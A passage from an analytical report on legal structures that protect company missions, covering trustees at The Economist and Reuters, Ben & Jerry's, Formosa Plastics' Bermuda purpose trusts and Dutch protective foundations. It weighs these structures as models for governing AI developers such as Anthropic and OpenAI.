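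The limits affected the next large sale. Lynn Forester de Rothschild decided to sell her family's stake in 2025 after failing to persuade the company to raise its profit margins and dividends, a person familiar with the process told Tani. Media groups including Axel Springer, a German publisher, examined the stake and came to believe that the company wanted a passive buyer who would please the trustees. In March 2026 the Canadian financier Stephen Smith agreed to buy 26.9% of the company, subject to the trustees' approval. He promised to leave its strategy and operations unchanged, according to The Irish Times' *Canadian billionaire Stephen Smith buys 27% stake in The Economist* (2026).

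Investors therefore accept these restrictions, at least at a company that made an operating profit of £48.1 million in 2025 and does not depend on its investors for new money. An AI developer that raises billions of dollars every year would have less bargaining power to impose such conditions.

### Guardians who do too much

Most critics of mission guardians expect them to do too little. Guardians have no financial reason to defend the mission, and they face constant pressure from founders, investors and employees who own shares. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) accept that this may happen but argue that guardians may also do too much. Investors cannot dismiss them, and nobody can design a bonus that rewards them for benefiting humanity. They may therefore harm both investors and the mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

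Their main evidence comes from Ben & Jerry's, founded in Vermont in 1978 and known for its progressive politics. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to give Ben & Jerry's a board of eleven directors. Nine of them chose their own successors, and only they could ask for one of the nine to be removed. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and it could stop uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

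For twenty years the two sides kept their disputes private. The directors say they persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont. They also considered suing Unilever at various times. The dispute that ended the arrangement concerned Avi Zinger, who had a licence to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and in territory Israel has held since 1967.

In July 2020 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. Zinger kept selling there, apparently because Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers based on where they live. A year later Ben & Jerry's announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added a sentence to the announcement promising that the ice cream would stay in Israel under a different arrangement, and the directors publicly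 disowned that sentence.

Customers organised boycotts against Unilever, and several American states together sold nearly $1 billion of investments in it. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave Zinger everything he needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories. The directors sued, and other lawsuits followed. In 2025 Unilever put its ice cream brands, including Ben & Jerry's, into a separate company. That December Ben & Jerry's introduced term limits and ousted Mittal, and most of the independent directors have since left.

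Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, when the attempt to fire Sam Altman nearly wiped out the investors and ended with safety-minded researchers leaving to found competitors. They think Anthropic is less likely to suffer such a crisis because a supermajority of its stockholders can end its trust, a power they call a kill switch.

### How strong is the Ben & Jerry's evidence?

The directors clearly ended up further from their goal. Before 2021 they could have tried to block the next renewal of Zinger's licence, and after 2022 he no longer needed one. The harm to investors is less certain. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that Unilever's shares fell 8% in the week after the announcement and by more than a fifth within six months, a loss of at least $20 billion. But in that first week Unilever also warned that rising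 costs would squeeze its profits, and the six months ended as investors reacted badly to its attempt to buy a consumer health business from the drug company GSK. The boycott probably cost Unilever something, but most of the $20 billion loss may have had other causes.

The directors also probably did not have too much power. They controlled neither the chief executive nor the factories, although Fried told Fortune that they could do whatever they wanted. They had just enough power to make the announcement and start a public fight, but no means of winning it. A board with full control of the company could have ended the licence. The lesson may be that it is dangerous to give guardians a broad and vague mission while someone else runs the business.

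Fried and Reiter's own evidence supports this reading. They note that the 2000 agreements listed specific social priorities, such as sustainable farming and opposition to growth hormones in milk, and described the mission as nonpartisan. In their view, a position on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict fitted neither description. The directors evidently disagreed, and nobody inside the company had authority to settle what the mission meant. A mission such as "ensuring AI benefits humanity" leaves even more room for disagreement.

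Fried has disclosed that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. His role does not undermine the documents he and Reiter quote, but much of what is known about that dispute comes from people who took part in it. Because their sample is small, Fried and Reiter do not claim that guardians will always cause harm, and they leave open whether society is better off with OpenAI's guardians or without them.

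### Were they really the first?

On a broad definition, Reuters had a mission guardian before Ben & Jerry's did. Its trustees had the power to block a takeover from 1984, sixteen years before Unilever made its agreement with Ben & Jerry's. If the trustees blocked a bid 40% above the market price, shareholders would lose that premium for the sake of independent news, and they could not dismiss the trustees for it. *The Economist*'s trustees can similarly stop a shareholder from selling to the highest bidder.

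Fried and Reiter's full claim covers only companies whose guardians had, from the beginning, a mission sharply at odds with investors' interests. They exclude Novo Nordisk and the chocolate maker Hershey on that ground, and Bosch because it has no outside investors of the relevant kind. They do not discuss the British trustees in setting out this claim, but could probably exclude them too. Banks and newspapers pay Reuters partly because they trust it, so independence usually helps profits. Reuters' trustees also cannot order it to give up a profitable product.

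The narrower claim is plausible, but it leaves only three companies as examples, and one of them has not yet had a crisis. The British cases are more useful for judging the proposed remedy. Reuters' investors have no kill switch, because any change to the founders' share needs the trustees' consent. Its trustees meet Fried and Reiter's definition of full insulation, yet in more than forty years they have caused nothing like the trouble at Ben & Jerry's. Their narrow powers limit how much damage they can do. A developer could therefore reduce the risk of overreach by letting investors remove the guardian or by giving the guardian less to decide.

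Each choice has a drawback. Fried and Reiter concede that the power to remove guardians makes them more likely to do too little, since they will avoid decisions that might get them dismissed. Fried and Reiter also describe investors as holding this power, whereas Mowshowitz concludes that at Anthropic the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A guardian with narrow powers can use them boldly but can do nothing about harms they don't cover.

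### A veto compared with a whole board

A veto over control or appointments seems easier to sustain than the power to choose a whole board. It is rarely used, and the rest of the time it has almost no effect on investors. Its holder does not need to understand the whole business, as with the veto share in steward-ownership. If the trustees use their veto, the company carries on as before, whereas directors who dismiss a chief executive must find a replacement while the staff decide whether to leave.

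Employees are also more likely to side with the guardian at a news publisher than at an AI developer. Journalists at *The Economist* benefit from trustees who protect them from a meddling owner, while employees who own shares in an AI developer may lose money when its guardian delays a model. The British arrangements have lasted partly because staff want what the trustees want, and it is uncertain how well a veto would survive at a company where they do not.

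The trustees' power over the editor is the closest model for something an AI developer could use for safety. An editor decides every week what the magazine prints, so the trustees influence thousands of decisions by approving one person. A developer could require its guardian's consent before it appoints or dismisses its head of safety. That officer would need authority to stop a release, because otherwise the guardian would be protecting someone who could only give advice. Reuters' weaker version, in which the trustees are entitled to consult the board about the editor-in-chief, would add little protection against a determined chief executive.

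### Deterrence or weakness

The trustees' history of Reuters mentions no occasion on which they cast the extra votes attached to the founders' share. Potential bidders may have stayed away because they knew they would lose, or the trustees may have preferred to agree with whatever the company proposed. Either would leave the votes unused, so the useful evidence comes from cases in which someone wanted something the trustees might refuse.

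At *The Economist* that evidence points mostly towards deterrence. The trustees made the 2015 sale conditional on limits to the buyer's power, and in 2026 their likely attitude seems to have shaped which buyers came forward. The second example depends on unnamed sources, and Axel Springer may have had other reasons not to buy. At Reuters the evidence is mixed. The trustees say they turned away early threats, but they approved the merger, the delisting and the Blackstone sale. They obtained substantial protections for two of these, so it would be unfair to call them a rubber stamp, but outsiders have little basis for saying which proposals they would have rejected.

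A lack of public conflict proves little about how well a guardian works. At Ben & Jerry's, the guardians and the parent company argued repeatedly in private but had no public fight for nearly two decades. An observer in 2019 who saw only the public record might have concluded that the guardians were either perfectly effective or irrelevant. A developer could make its own guardian easier to judge by publishing, after a suitable delay, each request for the guardian's consent, the answer and any conditions attached.

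## Formosa Plastics and the Bermuda purpose trust

The trustees of Reuters made a contract with press associations, whose members will notice if the news gets worse, but a trust that exists to serve society in general has no such partner. For two centuries, English courts have refused to uphold most trusts of this kind unless they are charitable. Bermuda and several other places with English-style law changed the rule by statute, and the founders of Formosa Plastics, one of Taiwan's largest business groups, then put shares now worth billions of dollars into Bermuda purpose trusts. Some of the founders' heirs have been challenging the trusts in court since 2018. Delaware, whose law governs Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), has also changed its rule.

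### Why English courts want a beneficiary

A family trust has beneficiaries who can sue the trustees, and in a charitable trust the Attorney General can act for the public. A trust for a non-charitable purpose has nobody in either role. In *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), a woman had left property to a bishop to spend on "objects of benevolence and liberality". The court decided that these words covered more than charity and that it could not supervise a trust nobody could ask it to enforce, so the property went to her relatives. Later judges allowed a few minor exceptions, such as trusts to maintain a grave or feed a pet.

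A trust with much the same aim as the trustees of Reuters and *The Economist* once failed under the rule. In 1945 the Astor family put nearly all the shares of *The Observer*, a British Sunday newspaper, into a trust whose purposes included good relations between nations and the independence of newspapers. An English judge held it invalid in 1952 because the purposes were vague and nobody could enforce them. Reuters avoids the problem because its trustees are legally the directors of a company that owns the founders' share.

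### Three statutes and the enforcer

Bermuda, Jersey and the Cayman Islands each began allowing non-charitable purpose trusts between 1989 and 1997. These trusts have no beneficiaries to enforce them in court, so all three jurisdictions had to decide who would do it. Usually, this role goes to a person called an enforcer.

| Place | Statute | Must the trust have an enforcer? | Who can ask a court to enforce it? |
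|---|---|---|---|
| Bermuda | 1989, rewritten in 1998 | Not since 1998 | Anyone the trust document appoints, the founder (unless the document says otherwise), a trustee, or anyone with a sufficient interest in the court's view. The Attorney General can apply if none of these is able and willing |
| Jersey | 1996 | Yes, and a trustee cannot fill the role | The enforcer, who has a duty to do so |
| Cayman Islands | 1997 | Yes | Only the enforcer, even if the trust also names people who may benefit |

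Of the three jurisdictions, Bermuda allows the most people to ask a court to enforce a purpose trust, but it doesn't require any of them to do so. The Cayman rule leaves enforcement to one enforcer, whom the founder usually picks, which suits a rich family that wants to keep quarrelling relatives out of court. Jersey's rule is the strictest, though the enforcer can still be a friend of the trustees.

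Jersey is also stricter about what a purpose trust may contain. Walkers' *Jersey's Royal Court holds that property of invalid non-charitable trusts* reports a 2024 ruling that a non-charitable purpose can invalidate a charitable one in the same trust. The Formosa trusts combine both kinds of purpose, and their opponents made a similar argument in Bermuda.

### The Wang brothers' trusts

The brothers YC and YT Wang built the Formosa Plastics group from the 1950s onwards. By 2000, investment companies under their control held about $1.8 billion of its shares. The Privy Council's *Grand View Private Trust Co Ltd and another v Wen-Young Wong* (2022) sets out what YC's daughter Susan Wang said about their intentions, which the court assumed to be true. She said the brothers wanted the shares to keep the group going and to benefit society, with their descendants acting as caretakers rather than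 inheriting the shares.

On 10 May 2001 the brothers set up two trusts in Bermuda. The Wang Family Trust is a purpose trust and, despite its name, can pay nothing to the family. Its purposes include holding group shares to secure the group's "continued growth, prosperity and competitive edge", supporting the brothers' charities and "improving the standard of living for mankind". The Global Resource Trust was an ordinary trust for the brothers' children and later descendants. It held a smaller block of group shares to give the family a personal reason to care how the group performed. The brothers had first considered letting the family members who ran the purpose trust benefit from it in a limited way, but chose to keep the rewards separate.

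Four more purpose trusts followed, one in 2002, two in 2005 and one in 2013, after YC's death. The Supreme Court of Bermuda's *Wong Wen Young v Grand View PTC Limited et al* (2022) put the disputed assets of all five at no less than $14 billion. YC's eldest son, Winston Wong, alleges that almost 90% of his father's personal fortune went into the trusts, according to Private Banker International. (Members of the family spell their surname either Wang or Wong.)

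Each purpose trust has its own trustee company, which exists only to serve as trustee. The first company's directors were two of YC's daughters, two of YT's sons and Wen-Hsiung Hung, a long-serving employee close to both brothers. The brothers' other 13 children had no seat. Baker McKenzie's *Europe* (2022) adds that the relatives on the boards also serve as the trusts' enforcers and protectors, and that no professional trustee is involved. Trustees need a protector's consent for certain decisions. Baker McKenzie acts for Winston Wong and has an interest in making the structure look bad, but its description of it as "somewhat circular" is fair, because an enforcer who sits on the trustee's board would have to sue a company he helps run. Jersey's ban on trustees acting as enforcers would prevent this only if it covered a trustee company's directors as well as the company.

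Even an independent protector might not add much oversight. *Litigation 2026* (Wasty, van Overdijk and colleagues) reports that Bermuda's courts have given protectors a narrow role. A protector should consent to any decision that a reasonable and informed body of trustees could make, even if the protector would have decided differently. The Privy Council was due to hear an appeal on the point in late November 2025.

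### The family trust that the trustees emptied

The first of the two lawsuits concerned the Global Resource Trust, which was meant for the family. By 2005 the brothers had decided to keep large shareholdings in their own names because they feared the public would lose confidence in the group if they gave up the shares. Their children would therefore inherit far more than the trust contained, and the brothers concluded that the children no longer needed it.

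The trustee could add or exclude "any person or class or description of persons" as possible beneficiaries. In September 2005 it excluded all the brothers' descendants, added the Wang Family Trust and transferred the whole fund to that trust. The same five people ran both trustee companies and did not ask a court to approve the decision. The fund was worth about $90 million when the brothers set it up and about $560 million by the time the case reached Bermuda's Court of Appeal.

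Winston Wong, whom YC had publicly banished from the business in the 1990s, sued with his grandson on 2 February 2018. A Bermuda judge ruled for them in June 2019, but the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in April 2020, according to Serle Court's *Wong v Grand View Private Trust Company Ltd*. On 8 December 2022 the Privy Council, Bermuda's final court of appeal, unanimously held the trustee's decision void.

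The first judge had relied on a rule that trustees cannot destroy the basic character of a trust. Mithani explains in *The Privy Council considers the purpose of a trust* that the Privy Council preferred to ask whether the trustee had used its power for the purpose it was given. The power to add and exclude people was meant to help the trustee benefit the family, but the trustee had used it to make sure that no family member could ever benefit. The trustee had done what the founders wanted in 2005, but their later wishes could not change what the power was for.

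This limits what trustees can do with broadly worded powers. If Anthropic's trustees used a power to amend their trust to gut its mission, a challenger could make the same argument, although a Privy Council ruling does not bind a Delaware court. The challenger would also need standing to sue. Winston Wong had standing because he was one of the people the trustee had excluded, and he stood to gain a share of $560 million. If the trustees of a purpose trust misapplied the same sum, nobody would have lost anything of their own.

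### The attack on the purpose trusts

Winston Wong began the second case on 21 February 2018, nineteen days after the first. He asked the court to declare all five purpose trusts void, and his cousin Tony Wang joined him in 2020. The Supreme Court of Bermuda's *Ruling on Summary Judgment Application Wong v Grandview* calls this case the "Main Action". It involves much more money than the first. If the cousins won, the shares would go to the brothers' heirs under Taiwanese inheritance law. The trial judge, Ian Kawaley, pointed out that the heirs would include the relatives defending the trusts, so those relatives were arguing against their own financial interest.

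The cousins' central claim was that the brothers had not understood what they were creating. YC had declined to take legal advice directly and relied on Susan Wang to deal with the lawyers. According to Baker McKenzie, the documents were in English, which he could not read. After setting up the first four trusts, the brothers kept directing them as if nothing had changed, and some of the managers seemed to think they could benefit from the trusts. Kawaley accepted much of this but found that the brothers understood the trusts well enough, and that the managers kept obeying the brothers out of deference to company icons and family elders.

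That finding saved the trusts, but it counts against seeing them as independent guardians. The trustee companies had formally controlled the shares since 2001, but the founders controlled them in practice for as long as they were able to. Trustees who owe their position to a founder may defer to that founder at an AI developer too.

The cousins also argued that the purposes were too uncertain. Bermuda's statute requires purposes to be clear enough for trustees to carry out, and the trusts' purposes include solving mankind's problems "from the root". Kawaley agreed that some of the purposes were uncertain on their own. According to Baker McKenzie, he asked whether one could tell if a proposed use of the money fell within the purposes and, if not, whether the doubt made the whole trust unworkable. He also rejected the argument that Bermuda forbids mixing charitable and non-charitable purposes.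 In June 2022 he held all five trusts valid, reasoning partly from Bermuda's wish to attract foreign investors.

In the cousins' only success, Kawaley set aside the transfer of YC's half of the assets in the 2013 trust, because authority over those shares had passed to YC's estate when he died. Baker McKenzie says the trust itself was set aside, but the judgment set aside only the transfer.

Both sides appealed. The Court of Appeal for Bermuda proposed a ten-day hearing from 13 January 2025 (*Wong Wen Young v Grand View*, 2023). The hearing took place that month, but Wasty and colleagues, whose firm acted for Hung's estate, were still waiting for the judgment when they wrote later in 2025. The 2022 ruling on certainty is therefore best treated as provisional.

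### Nobody sued over the purpose

In both cases, the people who sued wanted the shares for the family. No one asked a judge to make the trustees serve the trusts' purposes better. The litigation therefore shows that a purpose trust can survive a very expensive attack by heirs, at least at first instance, but it provides almost no evidence about whether enforcers do their job.

A conflict between the Wang Family Trust's purposes shows how weak enforcement might be. The trust is supposed to promote the Formosa group's prosperity and also to raise mankind's standard of living. In 2016 waste from a group steel plant in Vietnam killed fish along some 200 kilometres of coast, and the company agreed to pay $500 million in compensation. If the trustees pressed the group to change its practices, they did so privately. A Vietnamese fisherman could try to persuade a Bermuda court that he had a sufficient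 interest in enforcing the trust, but he would first have to know that it existed and what its terms were.

A lenient test of validity allows broad purposes, which are harder to enforce because more decisions fit within them and a judge can less often find that trustees have breached them. "The long-term benefit of humanity" would probably pass Kawaley's test, since some uses of power plainly fall outside it. But reasonable people would disagree about whether the trustees should have opposed a particular model release, so a court would almost certainly leave that decision to the trustees.

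### Delaware and Anthropic's trust

Eldar and Ørberg note that Delaware passed its purpose-trust statute in 2008 and amended it in 2025. The statute lets a non-charitable trust without identifiable beneficiaries last forever. The trust document can name the people who may enforce the trust, and under the version of the statute in force when Anthropic wrote its trust, a court could appoint someone if the document named nobody. Delaware's attorney general supervises charities, including the OpenAI Foundation, but has no similar role for private purpose trusts. The LTBT therefore lacks the public backstop that Bermuda provides.

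Anthropic's trust document names the company and groups of long-standing stockholders as enforcers. The company is a doubtful enforcer because it acts through its board, and the trustees elect four of the seven directors. Those directors would have to sue the people who elected them and can replace them, which is nearly as circular as the Formosa arrangement. Stockholders are more independent of the trustees, but most have more reason to complain that the trustees are too cautious than that the trustees are neglecting safety. Some early investors and employees care about the mission and might sue to protect it. Members of the public who bought shares in November 2026 probably cannot sue, because the trust requires a minimum holding and a minimum period of ownership. Anthropic's lawyers gave neither figure when they described the trust on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance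 in 2023.

According to the same account, the trustees receive advance notice of certain important board actions and may request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse a request, for example to protect customers' confidential information or because the effort would clearly outweigh the benefit. The trustees serve one-year terms and must consult the company's directors and chief executive before they appoint a new trustee. Short terms make it easy to drop a trustee who does no work, but also one who disagrees, and a majority of Tata's trustees has used such an opportunity.

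Outsiders have none of these rights. They can read what Anthropic files as a listed company and see who joins its board, but Delaware law does not oblige the trustees to publish minutes or explain why they chose a director. If the trustees asked for safety information and the company refused, the public would probably not hear of it. A developer could improve on this under existing law by naming an enforcer with no ties to the company, such as a university or a retired judge, and giving the enforcer the trustees' right to information and a budget for lawyers. The enforcer could then publish a yearly statement of whether the trustees had received what they asked for. The company would have to trust an outsider with secrets, and a badly chosen enforcer could tie the trustees up in litigation.

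### Why there is so little evidence

There is very little systematic evidence on how purpose trusts perform as company owners, compared with decades of Danish research on enterprise foundations. Eldar and Ørberg rely on studies of those foundations when they discuss how well companies perform under non-profit control. It would be a mistake to apply the results to purpose trusts, because Danish foundations publish accounts and answer to a public supervisor.

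Secrecy is a large part of the reason. No public register lists Bermuda's purpose trusts with their terms and assets, and much of what outsiders know about the Formosa trusts came out because relatives sued. Such cases are unrepresentative, since a trust that ran smoothly for thirty years would produce no court judgment. Purpose trusts are also a young legal form, and many do not govern a business. Banks often use them to hold the shares of a shell company created for a single loan or bond issue, so that neither the bank nor the borrower owns it.

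The purpose trusts that do own real businesses were mostly set up for succession or tax planning, which makes fair comparison difficult. The Wang brothers wanted to keep their family from dividing a group that was already very successful. The Wang Family Trust's holding grew from $567 million in 2001 to an estimated $3.5 billion or more by the time of the appeal in the first case, but that growth can't be credited to the trust without a similar group under different owners for comparison. Eldar and Ørberg explain that Patagonia's owners gave a purpose trust the votes but not the profits for tax reasons, because the non-profit that receives the profits pays no tax on them if it does not manage the company. The LTBT may eventually be easier to study, since it elects most of the board of a listed company whose results and directors are public.

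## KPN, Mylan and the Dutch protective foundation

A Dutch protective foundation normally holds no shares in the company it protects. It has an option to take up voting shares when someone threatens the company, and it gives them up once the threat has passed. By contrast, Anthropic's trustees and the trustees in Bermuda hold their shares all the time, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls its company permanently. Two protective foundations opposed takeover bids worth billions, for the telephone company KPN in 2013 and the drug maker Mylan in 2015, and both bidders withdrew. The Netherlands also has a company court that can suspend directors and temporarily take votes away from shareholders, as it did at the chip maker Nexperia in 2025.

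### How the option works

A company that wants this protection sets up a foundation with an independent board and grants it a call option, which gives it the right to buy new preference shares on fixed terms. These shares carry ordinary votes but only a small fixed claim on profits. Shareholders must authorise the share issue, usually before the company lists. Covington's *The Dutch Poison Pill* (2015) explains that the foundation can then exercise the option at its sole discretion.

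The shares cost little because the foundation pays only a quarter of their nominal (face) value, which is usually far below the market price. PostNL, the Dutch postal company, reported for 2021 that its preference shares had a nominal value of €0.08, of which its foundation would pay €0.02 at first. The foundation had a credit facility to cover the cost.

Suppose a company has 100 million ordinary shares with a nominal value of €0.10, trading at €20 each, and a bidder has bought 30 million of them. The foundation takes up 99,999,999 preference shares at €0.025 each. For about €2.5 million it gets almost half the votes in a company worth €2 billion, and the bidder's share of the votes falls from 30% to 15%. The foundation wins any simple-majority vote unless every ordinary share is voted against it. Some shareholders always stay away, which raises the foundation's share of the votes cast.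 If holders of 70 million ordinary shares vote, the foundation has 100 million of 170 million votes, or 59%.

When the threat has passed, the company cancels the preference shares and repays the €2.5 million with a small return. The bidder then has 30% of the votes again. Ordinary shareholders lose voting power temporarily but almost none of the company's value. An American poison pill instead lets every shareholder except the bidder buy new shares at a discount, which makes the bidder's stake worth less. The target's own board also decides whether to keep an American pill in place, while people outside the company decide whether to use the Dutch option.

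### KPN against América Móvil

KPN's foundation dates from 1994, when the Dutch state privatised the company. Under Foundation Preference Shares B KPN's *Agreements with KPN*, the foundation could acquire as many preference shares as KPN had shares in issue, minus one. The 1994 agreements also let KPN place shares with the foundation, so the company could start the defence itself.

América Móvil, a Mexican group controlled by Carlos Slim, owned just under 30% of KPN when it announced on 9 August 2013 that it intended to bid for the rest at €2.40 a share. It had not consulted KPN first. The foundation expressed concern four days later and exercised its option on 29 August, according to Foundation Preference Shares B KPN's *Press releases*. It received 4,258,098,272 shares with a nominal value of €0.24 each, and paying a quarter of that value cost about €255 million.

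The foundation objected more to how América Móvil made its bid than to a takeover itself. In its statement that day, it called the approach hostile and said that América Móvil should negotiate with KPN's board and the Dutch government (Stichting Preferente Aandelen B KPN, 2013). It expected agreements on jobs, strategy and infrastructure, including how long each promise would last and who would ensure that América Móvil kept it.

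América Móvil withdrew its bid in October. It blamed KPN's refusal to negotiate without a higher price, according to International Business Times' *Mexican Tycoon Carlos Slim Withdraws Bid For Dutch Cell Company KPN*. The Dutch economy minister had also raised national security concerns. The foundation was therefore not the only obstacle, though it had made success almost impossible.

On 10 November the foundation asked KPN to cancel the shares. Shareholders agreed in January, and after a two-month objection period KPN (2014) announced the cancellation on 21 March. The shares had existed for nearly seven months, about five of them after the bidder had gone. The legal steps took months, though the foundation seems to have wanted the shares cancelled quickly. Foundation Preference Shares B KPN's *Policy of the Foundation* says that managers should not ignore a change in the balance of power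 among shareholders for long.

KPN's shares closed at €2.48 in November 2013, according to VCPost's *KPN Foundation to give up shares in Royal KPN post-Slim bid* (2013). That was about 3% above the offer, so shareholders who kept their shares had lost nothing by then. They might have received more if América Móvil had negotiated and raised its price, but there is no way to know.

### Mylan against Teva

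Mylan, an American drug company listed on the Nasdaq and run from Pennsylvania, moved its legal seat to the Netherlands in February 2015. On 3 April it signed an option agreement with a new foundation. Later that month Teva, an Israeli rival, proposed to buy Mylan for $82 a share, half in cash and half in Teva shares. Mylan was then trying to buy Perrigo, another drug company.

The foundation exercised its option on 23 July and acquired 488,388,431 preference shares (Mylan (2015)). The shares had a nominal value of €0.01 each and cost the foundation about €1.2 million. They carried roughly half the votes in a company for which Teva had offered $40 billion. The foundation argued that the takeover would damage competition in generic drugs, according to Drug Store News' *Dutch foundation exercises full call option on Mylan shares* (2015). It also said it wanted "a level playing field" and would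 not otherwise use its votes to influence the Perrigo decision. Teva called the exercise unwarranted and noted that Mylan's shareholders could challenge it under Dutch law.

Teva withdrew four days later. Mylan's lawyers at Cravath call this a successful defence in *Mylan's Successful Takeover Defense Against Teva's $40 Billion Hostile Bid* (2015). But Teva agreed to buy Allergan's generic drugs business the day it withdrew, so it may simply have found a willing seller. In September the foundation asked for its shares to be cancelled, and the cancellation took effect in March 2016, nearly eight months after the foundation exercised its option.

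Mylan's shareholders did worse than KPN's. The share price fell to about $56 on the day Teva withdrew, nearly a third below its $82 offer, and the Perrigo deal failed that November. However, part of the $82 was in Teva shares, which lost more than two-thirds of their value by the end of 2017. A shareholder who had accepted the offer and kept the Teva shares would then have had roughly $53 in cash and shares, compared with about $42 for a Mylan share. That assumes the merger would not have changed Teva's fortunes, which is doubtful. The defence probably cost Mylan's shareholders money, but much less than the initial gap between the offer and the share price.

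### When a defence goes too far

The leading Dutch decision is the Supreme Court's 2003 ruling on Rodamco North America, a property company that had issued shares to a foundation to resist the Australian group Westfield. The court accepted that a board may use a defence to preserve the status quo while it talks to the other side. The board must reasonably believe that this is necessary to protect the company and the people who depend on it, and the defence must be proportionate to the threat. The court added that a company generally cannot justify keeping a defence in place indefinitely.

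Takeover law also limits how long a protective foundation can hold a large block of votes. Anyone who acquires 30% of the votes in a Dutch listed company must normally bid for all its shares. Protective foundations are exempt, but for no more than two years after a bidder announces an offer.

The foundation at the engineering group Stork went further than the judges would accept. Two hedge funds with about a third of Stork's shares wanted it to sell several divisions, and called a meeting to dismiss its supervisory board. The foundation exercised its option in December 2006. The next month the Enterprise Chamber, the company court in Amsterdam, ordered an end to the preference shares, since the funds had been open about their plans and were not attempting a takeover. But the court also stopped the funds from putting the dismissal to a vote, and appointed three extra supervisory directors.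 A Dutch foundation therefore has far less freedom to protect managers from a disagreement over strategy than to protect a company from a change of control.

### The inquiry procedure

The Stork case reached the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, through a procedure called an inquiry. Shareholders with a large enough stake, trade unions and the company itself can request an inquiry, and the court's advocate general can request one in the public interest. Teva bought 4.61% of Mylan partly so that it could go to the Enterprise Chamber if necessary (Teva, 2015).

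The court first considers whether there are valid reasons to doubt that the company is soundly run. If there are, it appoints investigators, who often need more than six months. The court can find mismanagement, dismiss directors permanently or annul decisions only after the investigators report. In the meantime it may order immediate measures, such as suspending a director or placing shares with an administrator. These measures can remain in force until the proceedings end, so a director may be suspended for a long time before anyone has proved misconduct.

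### Nexperia

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech has owned it since 2018 through a Hong Kong company, Yuching. Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's founder, was Nexperia's chief executive. In autumn 2025 the Dutch economy minister and the Enterprise Chamber both intervened, using different laws for different purposes, though news reports often treat this as one government takeover.

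| | The minister's order | The court's measures |
|---|---|---|
| Began | 30 September 2025 | 1 October 2025 |
| Legal basis | The Goods Availability Act | The inquiry procedure |
| Aim | To keep chip supplies and know-how in Europe | To protect Nexperia and its business |
| Effect | The minister could block or reverse company decisions | The court suspended Zhang, appointed a director with a decisive vote and put all but one share with an administrator |
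| Later position | Suspended on 19 November 2025, except for a duty to report transfers of equipment and knowledge | Upheld in February 2026 and extended that November |

The minister accused Zhang of moving equipment, money and technology to a foreign company he controlled, and of planning to close or run down sites in Europe. The minister's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2025), denies that the state took control of Nexperia and says that the order let production and exports continue.

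Some of Nexperia's directors went to the Enterprise Chamber the day after the order. Just Auto reports Wingtech's complaint that the court took its first measures in a single day. Evertiq's *Nexperia CEO suspended after Dutch intervention, China exports blocked* (2025) reports that the court confirmed, after a hearing on 7 October, that there were valid reasons to doubt Nexperia's management. Yuching still owns the shares but has lost its majority of the votes. It kept one share so it could attend meetings and receive information.

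The two interventions were legally separate but connected. In a second letter, dated 3 December, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs acknowledged that the same conduct had prompted both, and that the state had joined the court case and supported the directors' requests. The minister also cited the court's measures as a reason he could safely suspend his order. But the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* says that the minister's order played no role in the February ruling. In that ruling, the court found that Nexperia had handled a conflict of interest without due care, but left the question of mismanagement to the investigation.

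The court kept Zhang away from the headquarters and the European factories but had much less success in China. China restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites on 4 October 2025, which forced Honda and other carmakers to stop some production. That month the Chinese subsidiaries stopped following instructions from Nijmegen. In August 2026 a court in Dongguan froze Nexperia's shares in four of them until 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*.

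On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to drop two of its claims in China and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business. Wingtech says the penalties can reach €300 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). It plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China. The ruling also let the court-appointed officials ask investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake. The officials say they have not decided to reduce Wingtech's ownership, but Wingtech accuses them of proposing to do so.

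More than a year after the first measures, the owner still has no control, and outsiders are discussing who might replace it. Even if Zhang did everything his accusers claim, a temporary measure can make the previous arrangement very hard to restore. Legal control was also of limited use where the people doing the work refused to cooperate, as at OpenAI in 2023.

### What the defences cost investors

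Research on how Dutch takeover defences affect company value is old and leaves much unsettled. In *Takeover Defences and IPO Firm Value in the Netherlands*, Roosenboom and van der Goot (2003) found that investors in initial public offerings paid less for companies that had adopted defences. Managers who already owned shares bore part of that cost, and some evidently thought keeping control was worth it.

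This is decent evidence that investors expected defences to harm them, but not that the foundation option in particular harms them. Dutch companies have often combined it with other devices, such as special shares that control board appointments. Companies that adopt defences may also differ in other ways that make investors cautious.

A small effect of a protective foundation on a company's share price would be hard to detect. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of receiving a bid over ten years, at 30% above the market price, and its foundation would drive away half of all bidders. Shareholders lose an expected 3% of the company's value (20% × 30% × 50%). If the foundation also leads the remaining bidders to pay 40% above the market price, shareholders get back 1% (10% × 10%), leaving a net cost of about 2%. Ordinary movements in share prices would easily hide a difference of that size,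 especially in a market as small as Amsterdam's.

### A dormant power over an AI developer

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic needs a protective foundation against a takeover, because their present structures keep bidders out. Anthropic might want one if it ever loses its founders' share. A more interesting use would be to let an outside body with no power in ordinary times take over certain decisions for, say, 90 days if a model seemed dangerous. Investors would probably accept this more readily than a permanent guardian, and the body would have little opportunity to pursue its own projects, which is the danger Fried and Reiter saw at Ben & Jerry's.

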